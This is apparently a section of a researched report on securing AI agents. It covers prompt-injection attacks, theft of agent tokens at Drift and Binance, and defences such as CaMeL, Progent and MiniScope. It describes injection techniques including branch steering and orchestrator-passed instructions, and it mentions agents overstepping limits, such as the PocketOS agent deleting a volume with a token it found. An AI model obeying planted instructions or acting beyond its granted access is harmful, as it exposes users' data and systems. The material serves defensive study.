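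Progress depends on the variety of attacks used in training. Research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) found that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated. Variety is hard to achieve because future attackers will have better models than those that produced the training examples.

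OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. The results suggest that models share weaknesses, so switching to another developer's model may give little protection from a strong attack. The Dziemian and Kurakin teams both conclude that agents also need defences outside the model.

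The two approaches affect different parts of the expected loss, which is roughly

n × p × L,

where n is the number of attacks, p the chance that one succeeds and L the average damage when it does. Suppose an outsider sends a hostile email to 1,000 companies whose assistants each have a 0.5% chance of obeying it. On average, five will obey. Better training might reduce this to one, but the companies cannot know p in advance because it depends on an attacker they haven't met. They do have some control over L, through the credentials and outbound channels they give the assistant. If it can only write drafts, and nothing it displays can load an outside address, the five that obey send nothing out by themselves.

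This is a reason to set an agent's access on the assumption that it will sometimes obey a stranger, even when its test results are excellent. Training is still worthwhile, particularly where removing access would make the agent useless. CaMeL is designed to keep more of that usefulness by combining a fixed plan with a record of where each piece of data came from. The permission checks in the EchoLeak and GitHub cases could not take the data's origin into account.

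## Attackers who take over a company's AI tools: Salesloft Drift and Binance

An outsider who sends a hostile email can misuse the access of the agent that reads it. An attacker who breaks into the company that runs an agent can get the access that all its customers have given the agent, without having to fool a model. Attackers did this in August 2025 with tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. In October 2026, attackers used an internal AI tool at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as a step in stealing about $6.3 billion.

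### One store of tokens for many customers

Suppose the maker of the travel agent sells it to 700 companies. An administrator at each company approves the connection once, and the maker receives a token that gives access to that company's mail and calendars. The maker has to keep the token because the agent often works when no employee is logged in. Each token works for only one company, so stealing one from a customer doesn't expose the others, but a thief who breaks into the maker's systems may find all 700.

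If the maker has a 1% chance each year of losing all 700 customers' tokens, the expected number of companies exposed is 700 × 0.01 = 7 a year. The expected number would be the same if each company kept its own token and had a 1% chance of losing it, but a thief would then have to break into each company separately. One break-in at the maker exposes all 700, so thieves can justify far more effort against it. Its chance of a break-in is therefore probably higher than a typical customer's, unless its security is also much better.

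### The theft from Drift's customers

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and can connect it to Salesforce, a service for keeping customer records. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to a company update quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's cloud environment on AWS and took the tokens for customers' connections. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

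From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). The attackers counted the records of customers, possible sales, users and support cases. They also queried users' names, email addresses, phone numbers and last login times.

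Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, think the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. After the export, the attackers searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. OpenAI's agents also searched for credentials once they were inside Hugging Face, but in the Drift attack the credentials were in ordinary business records. A customer who asks for technical help may paste a password into the message, and an attacker who reads the support record can then use it to enter a system that Drift never had permission to reach. To work out Drift's blast radius, a company therefore has to know what people have typed into the records as well as which permissions Drift has.

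Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably higher than 22, because some companies were still investigating or had said nothing, but it may be lower than 700, because some of the potentially affected organisations may not have lost data.

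On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Because the tokens identified Drift as the software using them, the companies could do this in one step, and customers could search their logs for activity by the Drift connection. But a log entry under Drift's name did not show whether Drift or a thief had made the request. A delegated token that also named the customer's employee would not have shown this either.

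The first warnings understated the problem. Google's advisory of 26 August repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, apparently eight days after the Salesforce ones, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

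Google's and Salesloft's accounts agree on the main events, but they are not fully independent. Google owns Mandiant, which investigated the break-in for Salesloft, and Mandiant staff contributed to Google's advisory.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and the second factor

Software that uses OAuth and has to keep working when its user is away usually holds an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token with each request, and this token typically expires within minutes or hours. It sends the refresh token only to the service that issues tokens, which returns a new access token. A refresh token may last for months or until somebody revokes it, so the issuer can keep access tokens short-lived without making the user log in again each time one expires.

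Expiry therefore gives much less protection if a thief takes both. Suppose an access token lasts for a time a. The thief can use the account for

- at most a, with the access token alone,
- until revocation, plus at most a, with the refresh token too.

Some services check only an access token's signature and expiry date, so the last token issued can keep working after access is revoked. According to The Hacker News, the Drift attackers had both access tokens and refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. If the access tokens had lasted an hour, a thief with only those would have had an hour of access. The period from 8 August to the revocation on 20 August was 12 days, or 288 times as long.

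Issuers have two common ways to make a stolen refresh token less useful. They can require software that runs on a server to prove its identity, usually with a secret, when it requests a new access token, though an intruder in Drift's cloud environment might have been able to read that secret too. They can also replace the refresh token each time the software uses it. If the thief and the genuine software both present the same token, the issuer learns that two parties have it and can cancel the access. This gives the issuer feedback that an ordinary refresh token doesn't, but the thief can still use the account until the second attempt.

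A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, does not protect a token that already exists. When an administrator connects Drift to another service, that service can ask for a password and a code before it issues the tokens. Later requests carry only a token, because the agent may be working when nobody is there to enter a code. The stolen tokens would therefore have worked even if every Drift customer had required a second factor from all employees. A second factor on Salesloft's own accounts might have kept the intruder out earlier, depending on how the break-in happened.

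### Tokens bound to a key

Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, so a service has no way to tell the software that received one from a thief who copied it. A key-bound token adds a test that the thief may fail. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key k into the text m of the token and signs it, producing the signature s. For each request r, the software uses its private key to compute a proof p. The service accepts the request only if

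Verify(issuer's public key, m, s) = true and Verify(k, r, p) = true,

and if k matches the fingerprint in m. For a bearer token, the first test is enough. In DPoP, an OAuth extension whose name stands for "demonstrating proof of possession", the signed part of r includes the type of request, the address and the time, so somebody who intercepts one proof can't use it for a different request.

This helps only if the private key is harder to copy than the token. If Drift had stored its keys next to its tokens, the attackers could have taken both. If the keys had been in a security chip or a separate signing service that never releases them, the copied tokens would have been useless on the attackers' own machines. They would have had to send every request through Drift's systems and would have lost access once Salesloft shut them out.

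Binding a token does not stop an attacker who controls the software itself and can make it sign requests. The signing service that Delinea proposed after the Hugging Face break-in has the same weakness. Only limiting what the token permits or checking the request itself can restrain such an attacker.

### The Binance theft

Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November, five days after the theft. It traces the attack to June, when Engineer A, who worked on its wallet systems, tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed the related credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and who his colleagues were. In September, they approached Engineer B with a fake job offer. After two interviews, he downloaded a coding assignment that installed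 malware on his work computer.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and another wallet developer, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer, they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers, the packages in which Binance's software runs. Nine days later, they used Engineer A's credentials from Engineer C's computer to deploy a container, then ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

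A key-bound token might have stopped the attackers at this point, because they had moved the credential from one engineer's computer to another's. But they had also compromised Engineer A's computer and might have been able to deploy the container from there. A token that permitted only certain containers, or a second person's approval for any change near the signing service, would have been a stronger barrier.

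The attackers could send requests to the signing service and get valid signatures for transfers outside the normal withdrawal process, so they did not need the wallets' private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reports no evidence that any keys had leaked. At least one of the affected wallets had no single key to steal, because it used multi-party computation, in which several systems each hold part of the key and sign together.

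The alert about large transfers came after the first money had gone. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent 233.46 million of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers. Binance then suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had also used the signing service to give their own program partial control over a wallet on the Ethereum network. This permission did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system, so Binance had to revoke it separately. As a protection against key theft, Binance had no single key that could revoke it immediately, so its staff had to develop a special procedure, which slowed the response. The last transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance revoked the permission 14 minutes later.

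Binance says the attack affected about $6.34 billion in assets. By 3 November, it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of that. Binance has promised to cover its users' losses. The FBI blames North Korea, which rejects the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

### What is known about the AI tool at Binance

Little has been published about the tool. Muncaster gives the date, the computer from which the attackers reached it and the two computers they took over with its help, but not what kind of tool it was or what permissions it had. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets. This overstates how direct the tool's role was, because they still needed Engineer A's credentials and the signing service.

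Several different failures would fit this account. The tool may have had permission to run commands on engineers' computers, in which case its access was too broad. It may have passed on a file or message that the other engineers trusted because it came from an internal system. Or the attackers may have exploited a software flaw that narrower permissions would not have contained. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, but this is only weak evidence that access was part of the problem, because Binance rebuilt or replaced every system touched in the attack.

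Binance is keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers can't use them. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the company has hired Mandiant and two other security firms to review its procedures. The firms' findings may show which explanation is right.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the tampered installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission, and says, "None of it required a model." This is convincing, since criminals used all of these methods before language models existed. The AI tool may still have mattered, because the attackers went through it to reach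 the two computers they needed, and nobody outside the investigation can say how easily they could have found another way.

Segal also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That is fair if he means attackers operating the tools themselves. A year earlier, the Drift attackers used an AI tool's access by stealing its tokens, but they did not operate the chat agent.

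Segal advises opening assignments like Engineer B's in a disposable virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software. That would have kept the malware off his work computer. Segal adds that an employee who suspects such an infection has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He does not claim this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports, which would give the companies an early warning that no permission system can provide.

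### Agent risk and ordinary supplier risk

Most of what went wrong at Drift could have happened with any supplier. Salesloft blamed the compromised GitHub account, not a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek. The attackers did not trick the chat agent's model, and the agent made no bad decision. A newsletter program that stored its customers' tokens in the same cloud environment would have exposed them too.

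Companies can't easily predict what access an agent will need, so they are tempted to grant broad access and leave it in place. An attacker who takes over the agent is then likely to find more to steal. Attackers could use the tokens stolen from Drift to read staff details and support cases, which is more than most conversations with a potential buyer would require. Drift's email connection was narrower in at least one respect. Google says the attackers could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected, and no others in the same company.

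An agent also becomes more useful with each system it can reach, so customers have a reason to keep adding connections. An attacker who breaches the supplier can then get into several of each customer's systems. This is why Google had to extend its warning from Salesforce to everything connected to Drift, and why its advice to customers begins with a review of all those connections.

Misuse of an agent's credentials may also be harder to notice. An export of every support case would stand out among an ordinary program's fixed requests, but an agent's requests vary, so an unusual one may be legitimate. The Drift theft is not good evidence for this, because the attackers left fairly clear signs. They sent some requests through Tor, and one of their programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. Salesforce would have refused the requests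 sent through Tor if it had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers.

That rule would have done little at Binance, because the attackers reached the AI tool from an employee's work computer and used another one on the day of the theft.

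## CaMeL, a system that plans before it reads

An outsider who plants text in an email relies on the agent reading it before choosing its next step. Feedback would have helped in most of the incidents so far, but here it lets the attacker influence what the agent does next. A developer can prevent this by having the agent choose its steps before it reads anything a stranger could have written. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, combines such a plan with a record of where each piece of data came from.

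### Fixing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute pattern, a planner turns the user's request into a list of steps and an executor carries them out. The planner is usually a strong language model. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that the executor can be a smaller model or ordinary code. Suppose an employee asks the travel agent to put the conference dates in her calendar. The planner writes three steps: search the mailbox, extract the dates, and create a calendar entry. If one of the emails tells the agent to forward her invoices, the executor has no forwarding step to run.

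Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request and P the plan, written as a program. If the tools return the values v₁, v₂ and so on, the tool call at step t is

cₜ = P(v₁, …, vₜ₋₁), where P depends only on u and other trusted information.

A stranger's text can change the values the plan uses but not the plan itself. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the hotel is full, try the next one", so the text can still affect which planned steps run.

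Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an injection can still manipulate the inputs to the planned tool calls. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website can get a phishing message into that email. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend further controls, such as giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs, so that nothing it reads during a step that adds up costs can make it send an email.

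### One request through CaMeL

Suppose the employee says, "Send the report to the address in the meeting notes." This simplifies an example from the CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. Willison (2025) discusses the paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, but never what the tools return. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

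```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Who should get the report?", notes)
report  = find_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the requested format, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the address without sending it to the privileged model.

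The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, though unlike Hardy's they describe data and don't give access to anything. A value z computed from x and y inherits the labels of both:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y),
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as a small function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

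Now suppose an outsider who can edit the notes replaces the client's address with his own. He doesn't need to write any instructions. The quarantined model correctly extracts the address from the notes, and a system with only a fixed plan would send him the report, because the plan ends with emailing that address. CaMeL's designers found this gap in Willison's proposal, which kept the two models apart but did not restrict where data could go.

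Whether CaMeL stops the email depends on its policy. A policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. The address came from notes that other people can edit, so under that policy the interpreter refuses to send the report or asks the employee first. It would do the same if nobody had changed the notes, because the label records who could have written the address, not whether the address is correct.

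Another rule looks at who may read the report. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe it as a standard policy for tools that send data out. An agent may send data d to the recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(d).

If the client already has access to the report, the real address passes without a question and the outsider's address fails. If the client doesn't have access yet, both addresses fail and the employee has to decide.

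CaMeL's check takes into account where the data came from, which the permission checks in the EchoLeak and GitHub cases could not do. But the check runs alongside the agent, and the mail service still receives only a valid token. Someone who steals the token, as the attackers did at Drift, can use it without going through CaMeL's interpreter.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), which CAISI used for its hijacking tests, is also the main benchmark for such defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. The planted text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, fixed code checks the simulated world, for example to see whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

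In the latest version of the CaMeL paper, from June 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, tested CaMeL against 629 attacks, and none succeeded.

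In later tests, CaMeL left many more tasks unfinished. It completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the *SecureClaw* run, which used an adapted version of the released code. The competing defence completed 59 but let a few attacks through. By Nikolaou and colleagues' figures, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

The policies probably explain much of the difference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL without policies did about as well as their own agent, but that turning the policies on cut the number of tasks it completed roughly in half, to 18 of 48. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, which included no attacks, CaMeL and their extended version of it both blocked the same 17 harmless plans. In real use, a person could have approved many of these.

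The perfect score against attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because AgentDojo's attacks no longer work on some undefended models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases from an extended AgentDojo against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and none succeeded. In a different test, described earlier, an adaptive attacker beat the same model in 65% of browser tasks. The better argument for CaMeL is its design. The privileged model writes the program without seeing planted text, so that text cannot add a step to it, however skilled the attacker is.

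That argument assumes that the interpreter labels data correctly, but the interpreter sometimes doesn't. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the notes mention a deadline. If the notes don't mention one, the variable keeps its trusted label, although whoever edited the notes has in effect chosen its value. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss such dependencies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

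### Agents that give instructions to other agents

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent. Many companies now use an orchestrator, an agent that hands parts of a task to specialised agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to this setup.

They set up an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL without extra policies, and asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The planners of the first two agents never saw this instruction. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its message to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request. The messaging agent's planner therefore treated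 the planted instruction as trusted and added a step to send the email.

The solution was to give the orchestrator two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's planner receives only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains something a tool returned. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with two channels.

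On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the second channel lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these two drops were smaller, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. This fits the designers' expectation that CaMeL will reduce performance less as models get better at planning and writing code.

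### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and clicks, normally choosing each action after seeing the result of the previous one. This is difficult for a planner that is not allowed to see the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of CaMeL's designers, addresses this by having the planner anticipate what might appear. The plan queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, tests the answer against an expected condition such as "is this the login page?", and follows the matching branch.

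Plans for computer tasks are long, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for an AgentDojo plan. About half of a computer-task plan consists of fallbacks that never run. Even so, the whole system used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, because the planner runs only once, at the start.

Foerster and colleagues say that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure counts a task as a success if any of five attempts works, which happened in 62 of 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent completed 31 tasks, or 28%, on the first attempt. A user would need some way to tell which attempt had succeeded, and a failed attempt might already have changed a file or submitted a form.

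An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on a site the attacker chose. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker adds nothing to the plan but chooses which part of it runs and what it acts on.

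CaMeL's policies are little help here. A policy can check who will receive an email, but a click at certain coordinates might close a notice, delete a file or make a payment, and the coordinates don't show which. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but their attacks got past both. An agent that can respond to more situations gives an attacker more ways to influence it, even if nobody can insert a new instruction.

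### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because their steps depend on text the planner cannot read. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to follow the instructions in an email that lists ten things to do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that agents are often useful because they can change course in response to new text. An agent asked to summarise a bug report may find that the report depends on a second one, which a good summary would also cover. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most of the unfinished tasks failed because the planner had committed to a plan before seeing the data.

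Foerster and colleagues reply that tasks depend less often than they seem to on what the agent reads, since a good planner can list the likely situations in advance. Their results support this for software with a limited number of usual screens. Planning ahead in this way doesn't help with the to-do list, which could contain any task.

Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. Its planner works one step at a time and normally receives only placeholders for untrusted text. It can open a placeholder, but from then on the system treats its decisions as untrusted, and any consequential action needs a person's approval. Prudentia, an agent Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can instead prompt the user to endorse the email before the agent opens it. That replaces ten approvals with one, but the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any line the user missed.

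### Who writes the policies and answers the questions

CaMeL's designers write that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved." They concede that someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and that users who are asked for approval too often end up agreeing to everything. Willison is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about policies, because he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions hard to understand after two decades of working on application security.

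The right policy also changes with each request. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project, Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs a different policy, and by then it has already read untrusted text. They suggest that software could derive the policy from the request, but list this as an unsolved research problem.

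Nikolaou and colleagues' *CaMeLoT* allows rules about a whole plan, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, or that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on. It checks the plan against these rules before any tool runs and sends a failed plan back to the planner for repair. In one test, the user told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. *CaMeLoT* caught the resulting plan, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which tracked only untrusted data, let it through. But the checks depend on how well people write the rules, and some facts are available only at run time. *CaMeLoT* could fully check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance.

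Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to systems like CaMeL. It scores an undefended agent as if nobody needed to check its actions, but many real products ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before each consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%, because they asked only when an action would break a policy. Across the tasks it completed, FIDES needed about 19 approvals, compared with 48 for the ordinary agent.

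Tracking where data comes from can therefore reduce the number of questions, at least compared with an agent that asks about everything, and make each question more useful. The employee learns more from "This address comes from a file that four people can edit" than from "Send this email?" Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such messages to future work.

### A wrong plan carried out faithfully

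CaMeL protects the plan from outsiders, but the plan may still be wrong. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both systems because the permitted plan did not do what the user asked. They expect stronger planners to make fewer such mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues say that tracking data cannot protect against a model that misunderstands its task.

An agent following a fixed plan can miss an error that a step-by-step agent might notice. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe cases in which one agent asked another for data on a particular machine or dates, and the second agent could not find it and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. Because the first agent was running a program written beforehand, it could continue without noticing the substitution. It had no feedback on whether the data matched its request, and a similar lack of feedback about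 the target contributed to several of the deletions.

At PocketOS, the agent met an unexpected credential mismatch and improvised a fix by searching for another token and deleting a volume. A plan for routine work would not have included those steps, so an agent with a fixed plan would probably have stopped with an error. But in Wang and colleagues' rebuild of the Replit incident, the damage came from running the software's tests, which any sensible plan for fixing a bug would include. No outsider had influenced that step, so a policy based on the origin of data would not have blocked it.

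Foerster and colleagues point out that a person or program can inspect a complete plan before it runs, which is impossible when the agent chooses each step as it goes. Inspection would help with a plan that openly included "delete the volume", but a reviewer would probably approve "run the tests" unless they knew that the tests used the live database. Fixed plans are also generally a poor fit for programming, because the next step often depends on an error message that the agent hasn't yet read.

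## Permission checks and human approval in coding agents

Fixed plans rarely suit programming, so products such as Claude Code let the agent choose each step as it goes. A rule-based program, a second model or the user checks each tool call before it runs.

### Checking a call outside the model

Every tool call passes through the harness, so the harness is a natural place to check calls. When an agent proposes to write a file, for example, the harness first sends the tool's name and arguments to a policy program, which compares them with its rules and with context such as the user's task. The program then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent in which a refusal cancels the call and returns the reason to the model, so the agent gets feedback before it does any damage.

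Models are not good at limiting their own access. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. A rule-based permission check gives the same answer regardless of the model's reasoning. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has and, by default, do not check individual calls, so an agent with a mail tool can write to anyone.

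Permission rules work best when a tool's input has separate fields. A rule can check the recipient of an email, but a shell command is a single string, and many different strings can delete the same folder. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. An automated tool found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks any action its writer overlooked.

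### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use such a list of permitted actions. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. A policy P allows a call c if

no "forbid" rule matches c, and at least one "allow" rule does.

Progent blocks everything else. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

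In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model that has seen only this request writes the first policy, which allows a search for that email and nothing more. The to-do list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the necessary tools, and once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, it narrows the new rules:

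```
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent still posts the summary.

The planted text might also persuade the model that writes the policy to add a rule for sending email. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy P′ with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

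A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that decides logical statements, checks whether an update would allow a new call, covering all possible arguments. Any update that would do so needs approval. This includes updates that allow the tools for Alice's to-do list, because the solver can detect that permissions are growing but cannot determine whether they should.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These tests approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the results mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good rules and provide little evidence about the value of the approval step. The first policy alone, with no updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Human review brought it to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed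 a reviewer with strong security awareness.

Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which suggests a light burden, though one task can involve several updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that it does not cover attacks on the agent's written answers. The solver can't detect that a first policy is too broad, because it only compares later policies with earlier ones.

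### MiniScope's smallest set of permissions

Progent's rules restrict individual calls. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, instead work out which OAuth scopes an agent should request for a task. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver chooses a set X of scopes that

minimises Σ cost(s) over all s in X, while at least one scope in X permits each planned call.

A scope's breadth is the number of operations it permits. Suppose a task needs to list events and check availability. One scope permits listing and two other operations, a second permits the availability check and three others, and a third permits both plus three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call selects the first two, which together permit seven operations, while the third alone permits only five. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, an agent can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations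 in more than one way.

If the task needs new scopes, the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope then rejects any call outside the granted scopes. If an agent is reading mail and a planted instruction leads it to plan a deletion, the user sees a request for permission to delete mail, which is a useful warning.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. The comparison counted MiniScope's own solution as the best set, so no model could score higher than MiniScope.

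Six of the ready-made connections that ChatGPT and Claude offer to outside services requested more access than their listed functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised only for reading mail. Scopes covering 32 operations would have been enough for that, but its scopes covered 50, including changing and deleting mail.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, because a scope that permits ten kinds of reading is rated as riskier than one that permits only deletion. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures. There may also be more than one smallest set, a possibility MiniScope does not discuss, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Two sets might each be impossible to reduce but expose different data, and someone then has to decide which exposure is worse.

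MiniScope's tests did not measure attacks. Its scopes are coarser than Progent's rules, a tradeoff Zhu and colleagues accepted to keep the number of questions down.

### Credential brokers

A policy program controls an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. PocketOS's agent found a token in a file and used it directly. A credential broker prevents this by holding the credential itself and performing permitted operations for the agent. With MiniScope's broker, the agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope, which attaches the user's real credential after a call passes the check. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design called SUDP, in which the user approves one precisely described operation and a custodian carries out only that operation.

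Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however it reasons. But the agent can still ask the broker to use the credential, so the broker needs good rules about which requests to allow. The same is true of the proxy that Tailscale suggested for Hugging Face.

A broker's rules can be narrower than the scopes a service offers. Railway listed no token limited to managing web domains, but a broker could have held PocketOS's account-wide token and forwarded only requests about domains. The request to delete the volume would then have failed. But a broker for many services or customers holds many credentials in one place, which is what made Drift worth attacking.

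### The gap between checking and acting

A correct decision to allow an action may be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose a policy program lets an agent delete a folder called "build" because it contains only temporary files. If another program replaces that folder with a different one of the same name before the deletion, the agent deletes files that nobody checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Agents tend to widen the gap because they queue work, run several tasks at once and wait for people to answer approval prompts.

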